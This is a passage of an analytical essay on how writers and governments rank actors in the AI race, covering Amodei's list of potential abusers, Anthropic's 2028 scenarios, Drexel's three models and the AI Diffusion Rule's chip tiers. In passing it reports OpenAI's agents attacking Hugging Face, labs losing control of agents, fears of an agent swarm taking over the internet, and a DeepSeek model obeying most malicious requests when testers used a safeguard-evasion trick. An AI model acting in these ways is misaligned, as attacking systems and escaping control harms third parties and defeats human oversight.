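| 4 | AI companies | They have the models, the expertise, the data centres and daily contact with millions of people | They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of the abuse would be illegal |

The order doesn't follow from the three criteria alone, because Amodei gives them no weights. Ranking by access to AI would put the leading American companies and the American government above China, and ranking by political power would probably put the American government first. China comes first because of its record of repression and the possibility that it will overtake the United States.

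"Severity" could mean how bad an actor's victory would be, in which case someone who accepts Amodei's account of the Party can easily put China first. It could also mean how much each actor adds to the total danger, as in the example of A and B. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States has a 60% chance of gaining a decisive advantage and China has a 12% chance. If an American government had a 10% chance of abusing its victory, China would add more danger only if its own chance of abuse were above 50%. If the American chance of abuse were 25%, the United States would add more danger even if China were certain to abuse its victory, since 0.6 × 0.25 is 0.15 and China's maximum is 0.12. The order of Amodei's first two places therefore depends on how well American safeguards would work after a victory, and he thinks AI may weaken them.

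The last two places are closer. A Gulf monarchy with a large data centre would need to obtain a frontier model and keep it up to date, whereas a company that develops such models can already do both. Amodei puts companies lower because they would have to break the law in plain view of a state with police and an army. Forethought, which doesn't sell AI models, reaches a similar conclusion about companies for similar reasons. But both arguments depend on the government noticing in time. In a very fast intelligence explosion, officials might not understand what the company had built until they could no longer stop it.

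Amodei admits that it is awkward for the head of an AI company to rank AI companies. His ranking suits Anthropic. His first defence would deny China the chips that Anthropic's Chinese competitors need, and his second would supply AI to American and allied defence agencies, which are Anthropic's customers. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic filed a draft for a stock market listing in early June, so policies that help it against competitors may soon benefit public shareholders too.

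On the other hand, he could easily have left companies off the list. He says that ordinary corporate governance is probably inadequate for them, and suggests that they publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without oversight, and not to use their products for propaganda. These promises would do little to constrain a company unless somebody could enforce them. The order of his list is best judged by his argument for it, without extra weight because he is an insider.

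The limits he would place on democracies mostly protect their own citizens. He would forbid domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright. He would allow autonomous weapons and AI strategists only under strict oversight, because he fears that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Abroad, he wants an international taboo on some offensive uses of autonomous weapons, but he also wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to weaken autocracies from inside.

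Current Affairs attacks Amodei on this point, noting that the government he wants to arm had just invaded one sovereign country and was trying to starve another. This objection again applies the conduct criterion. Amodei's argument depends on democracies using overwhelming military superiority only to contain autocracies, and the American record since 1979 gives other countries reason to doubt that they would.

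A stable balance of power wouldn't satisfy him either. If China and the United States each had powerful AI and neither could defeat the other, the Party could still make its rule over the Chinese people permanent. He raises the possibility that autocracy is unacceptable once powerful AI exists. Someone who cares about people in China has good reason to take this seriously. His position also means that Beijing can't make itself safe from his strategy merely by leaving other countries alone.

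### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) reduces the field to two sides, the democracies and the Chinese Communist Party. It describes how 2028 might look depending on what the US government does about chips and distillation.

| | Washington tightens its controls | Washington leaves the loopholes open |
|---|---|---|
| American lead in capability | 12–24 months and growing | A few months |
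| Use of AI worldwide | Most of the economy runs on American AI | Cheap Chinese AI spreads, especially in poorer countries |
| Cybersecurity | Democracies repair their systems and keep Chinese hackers out | Chinese hackers get into infrastructure in most countries |
| Rules for AI | Democracies set them | Authoritarian governments help to shape them |

Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another study estimates that stricter export controls would give America about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Anthropic therefore attributes much of China's progress to evasion. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China, and Chinese companies reportedly rent restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Anthropic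 asks Washington to close these routes, deter distillation and promote American AI abroad.

Its evidence about character combines repression in China with carelessness in Chinese laboratories. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by 2025. In a government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for evading safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These results are good evidence that Chinese companies are less cautious, but they don't show what the Party would do with a model that worked perfectly.

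The bad scenario is also milder than Anthropic's introduction to it. Anthropic first warns that China could overtake America, but in the full scenario Chinese models are still a few months behind. Anthropic says they are "at least several months" behind now, so the failure it describes is fairly close to the present situation. The paper includes no scenario in which democracies abuse a large lead or tighter controls provoke China into sabotage.

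The argument depends most on the claim that China will cooperate on safety more readily when it is far behind. A weaker China would have less to bargain with, but also more reason to suspect that safety rules would keep it weak. In WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power. In its paper, Anthropic supports talks between experts but doesn't say what the United States would offer in return for Chinese restraint.

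Anthropic already applies its classification to customers. Chhabra (2025), who leads its national security policy, testified to the Senate that since September 2025 Anthropic has refused access to any company majority-owned by firms headquartered in a restricted region such as China. This rule bars a careful Singaporean company with a Chinese parent but not a careless American one. Ownership is a crude sign of intentions, but it is easy to check, and Beijing can pressure a Chinese parent however well its subsidiary behaves.

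### How far the leader can slow down

By September, Amodei wanted everyone to develop AI more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet. He proposes that companies in democracies first admit outside evaluators, then agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The democracies would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

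In Bauschard's account of Amodei's position, China limits the second step because democracies that slow down by more than their lead would let Chinese projects pull ahead. Amodei expects those projects to run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and to be able to dominate democracies militarily even if they escape those risks. He cites the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who had warned a few days earlier that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away, according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*.

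The contrast between careful Americans and careless Chinese is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, which Amodei wrote partly because an American company had lost control of its agents. He says similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he objects that Amodei treats a lead in AI as if it were military power. He also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by describing AI as an obedient weapon in the passage on China, when elsewhere in the essay it might escape human control. This second objection is less convincing, because Amodei treats the two as alternatives. He argues that China might lose control of its AI, and would be dangerous if it kept control.

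Bauschard's objection about provocation is more serious. According to NDTV, Amodei wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible" by withholding advanced chips and stopping smuggling and unauthorised distillation. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to AGI. A bigger lead would give American developers more time to work on safety, but it would also give Beijing more reason to act before they reached AGI. Amodei's argument holds only if the first effect outweighs the second.

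It also isn't obvious that every month of American delay costs a month of the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. They learn from American models, published methods and proven shortcuts, so they would have less to follow if American companies slowed down. Suppose that each month of American delay costs Chinese developers a fraction *f* of a month. A delay of *d* months then uses up only

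(1 − *f*)*d*

months of the lead. If the lead is six and a half months and *f* is 0.5, American companies could slow down by 13 months before losing it. The value of *f* is a guess, and it would fall as Chinese developers caught up and had less left to copy.

ChinaTalk expects the effect to depend on how companies slow down. If they finish models but release them later, Chinese companies have fewer new models to learn from, and the true gap may widen. Restricting American companies' computing power or their use of AI in research would shrink the lead, though probably not eliminate it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that this will matter more as AI does more of the research. If either is right, democracies have room to be more cautious than Amodei's limit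 allows, even if they accept everything he says about China's intentions.

### Whether a country's values travel with its AI

All these proposals assume that good political systems will produce AI with good effects. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, published by the magazine AI Frontiers, separates three ways in which a country's values might spread:

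- In breakaway dominance, one country makes a breakthrough that its rivals can't match, and its values spread along with its power.
- With encoded values, developers build values into their products, which carry them wherever people use them.
- In emergent control regimes, rivals slowly develop shared rules because each finds them useful.

Each model requires a different measure of power. Frontier capability matters most in the first model, and worldwide adoption matters most in the second. In the third, power depends on allies and diplomatic skill. A country could therefore lead on one measure and trail on the others.

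Drexel, of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, believes Washington focuses too much on breakaway dominance. Chinese developers are usually only months behind, and he notes that even America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted just four years. He thinks diplomacy did more than nuclear superiority to win the Cold War.

His account of encoded values is less favorable to the United States than the other classifications. Chinese regulations require AI to "uphold core socialist values", while America has no comparable plan for democratic AI. Its companies make tools that spread deepfakes and political manipulation, and some have helped build China's surveillance system. American engineers designed the internet to be open, but the Communist Party turned it into a censorship tool. An American victory would therefore not guarantee that people used AI in ways that support democracy, even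 in America.

Drexel still wants America to win. He proposes a presidential council or congressional commission to work out what democratic AI should do, and sees international rules partly as a way to beat China diplomatically. His plan works only if a government can define democratic AI and persuade companies to build it. The definition would also have to survive a change of president, since an administration could easily call whatever favoured its own party "democratic".

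### Tiers written into law

For a short time, US export rules classified most of the world's countries. On 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It limited how many advanced chips each country could buy, measured here in equivalents of Nvidia's H100.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
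|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | No national cap |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the Gulf monarchies | About 50,000 chips per country through 2027, with exceptions |
| 3 | About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran | Almost none |

Exceptions made the middle tier much less strict than it looked. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year didn't count towards a country's cap. A government could double its cap by signing a security agreement with the United States, and an approved company from the middle tier could buy up to about 320,000 chips by the end of 2027. The caps didn't apply to approved American cloud companies building abroad, but these companies had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and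 no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. The rule also restricted exports of the most powerful models' weights, unless the developers had already published them.

The tiers mainly measured whether Washington trusted a country to keep chips away from China. They were a poor guide to benevolence or legitimacy. Switzerland and Saudi Arabia shared a tier despite having little in common politically, and the EU was split, with ten members in the first tier and 17 in the second. Poland, a NATO ally, objected to being placed in the second tier. The weakest part of the rule was that it judged smuggling risk by country, because a well-run data centre in Poland could be safer than a badly run one in a first-tier country. The exceptions for approved companies only partly corrected this.

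The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, two days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with the dozens of countries it gave second-tier status. Anthropic had lobbied to keep the rule and tighten parts of it, while Nvidia, which wanted to sell more chips, had lobbied against it.

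No new set of tiers replaced it. Washington's licence requirements from 2022 and 2023 stayed in place for China and several dozen other countries, and the administration began making separate deals. In November 2025 it allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each. Both countries are the kind of state in Amodei's third category, and the deals let them acquire the large data centres that worry him.

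In January 2026 the Commerce Department also relaxed its policy on chip exports to China. It now reviews applications to sell chips about as powerful as the H200 case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse them. Sellers must have the chips independently tested in the United States and can send China no more than half as much of a product as they sell to American customers. NDTV reported in September that Trump was keeping the controls on the most advanced chips and chip-making equipment, and that Beijing had avoided the H200 to help its own chip industry.

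The controls cover chip sales but not remote rentals, so a Chinese company can lawfully use a chip in Malaysia that it would need a licence to import. According to Anthropic, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January to close that gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

### Who judges, and who is missing

The classifiers differ in how closely they examine their own side.

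| Classification | Who made it | How it treats its own side |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year lead, 2024 | The founder of an AI investment firm | Sees the temptation to abuse power, and relies on American institutions to resist it |
| Entente, 2024 | The head of an AI company | Sets no test for membership |
| Order of possible abusers, January 2026 | The same person | Ranks democracies second and AI companies fourth |
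| Scenarios for 2028, May 2026 | The same company | Leaves out abuse by the winning democracies |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | The American government | Puts no limit on how America uses its own chips |

Amodei's ranking comes closest to applying one standard to everyone, because he judges his own country and industry by the same criteria as China. But it puts all AI companies in one group, so it doesn't help someone decide whether to trust Anthropic more than xAI or Meta, although their grades in the AI Safety Index are very far apart.

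Most of these schemes also give little attention to countries without a frontier developer, which appear as markets, data centre sites or routes for smuggled chips. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, warns that these countries could lose influence over the rules for AI if the two leading powers treat it mainly as a race. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* adds that American efforts to slow China have disrupted global supply chains and held back an international safety framework. An analyst in Brazil or Indonesia might first ask which leader would be easiest to restrain, or how to avoid depending on any single one.

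Political language makes the judgement even cruder. *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that American officials cast the United States as a superhero and China as a supervillain. In NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*, Victor Gao, vice-president of a Beijing think tank, accuses the United States of pursuing "AI for evil", citing its military AI and closed models. He says that China wants AI to be used for good and will never allow any country to achieve AI dominance. Yet he also says that China is committed to AI leadership, and suggests that it could use its control of rare earths to deny America what it wants. Gao objects to American dominance much as Amodei objects to Chinese dominance, but neither objects to his own side leading.

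Outsiders could check some of these self-assessments. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit independent evaluators, but the evaluators will mostly examine whether the companies can control their models, and won't judge whether Anthropic should help decide which countries get chips. The American government has accepted even less scrutiny. Congress and the courts can investigate its military AI, but no independent inspector reports to the other countries that an American victory would affect.
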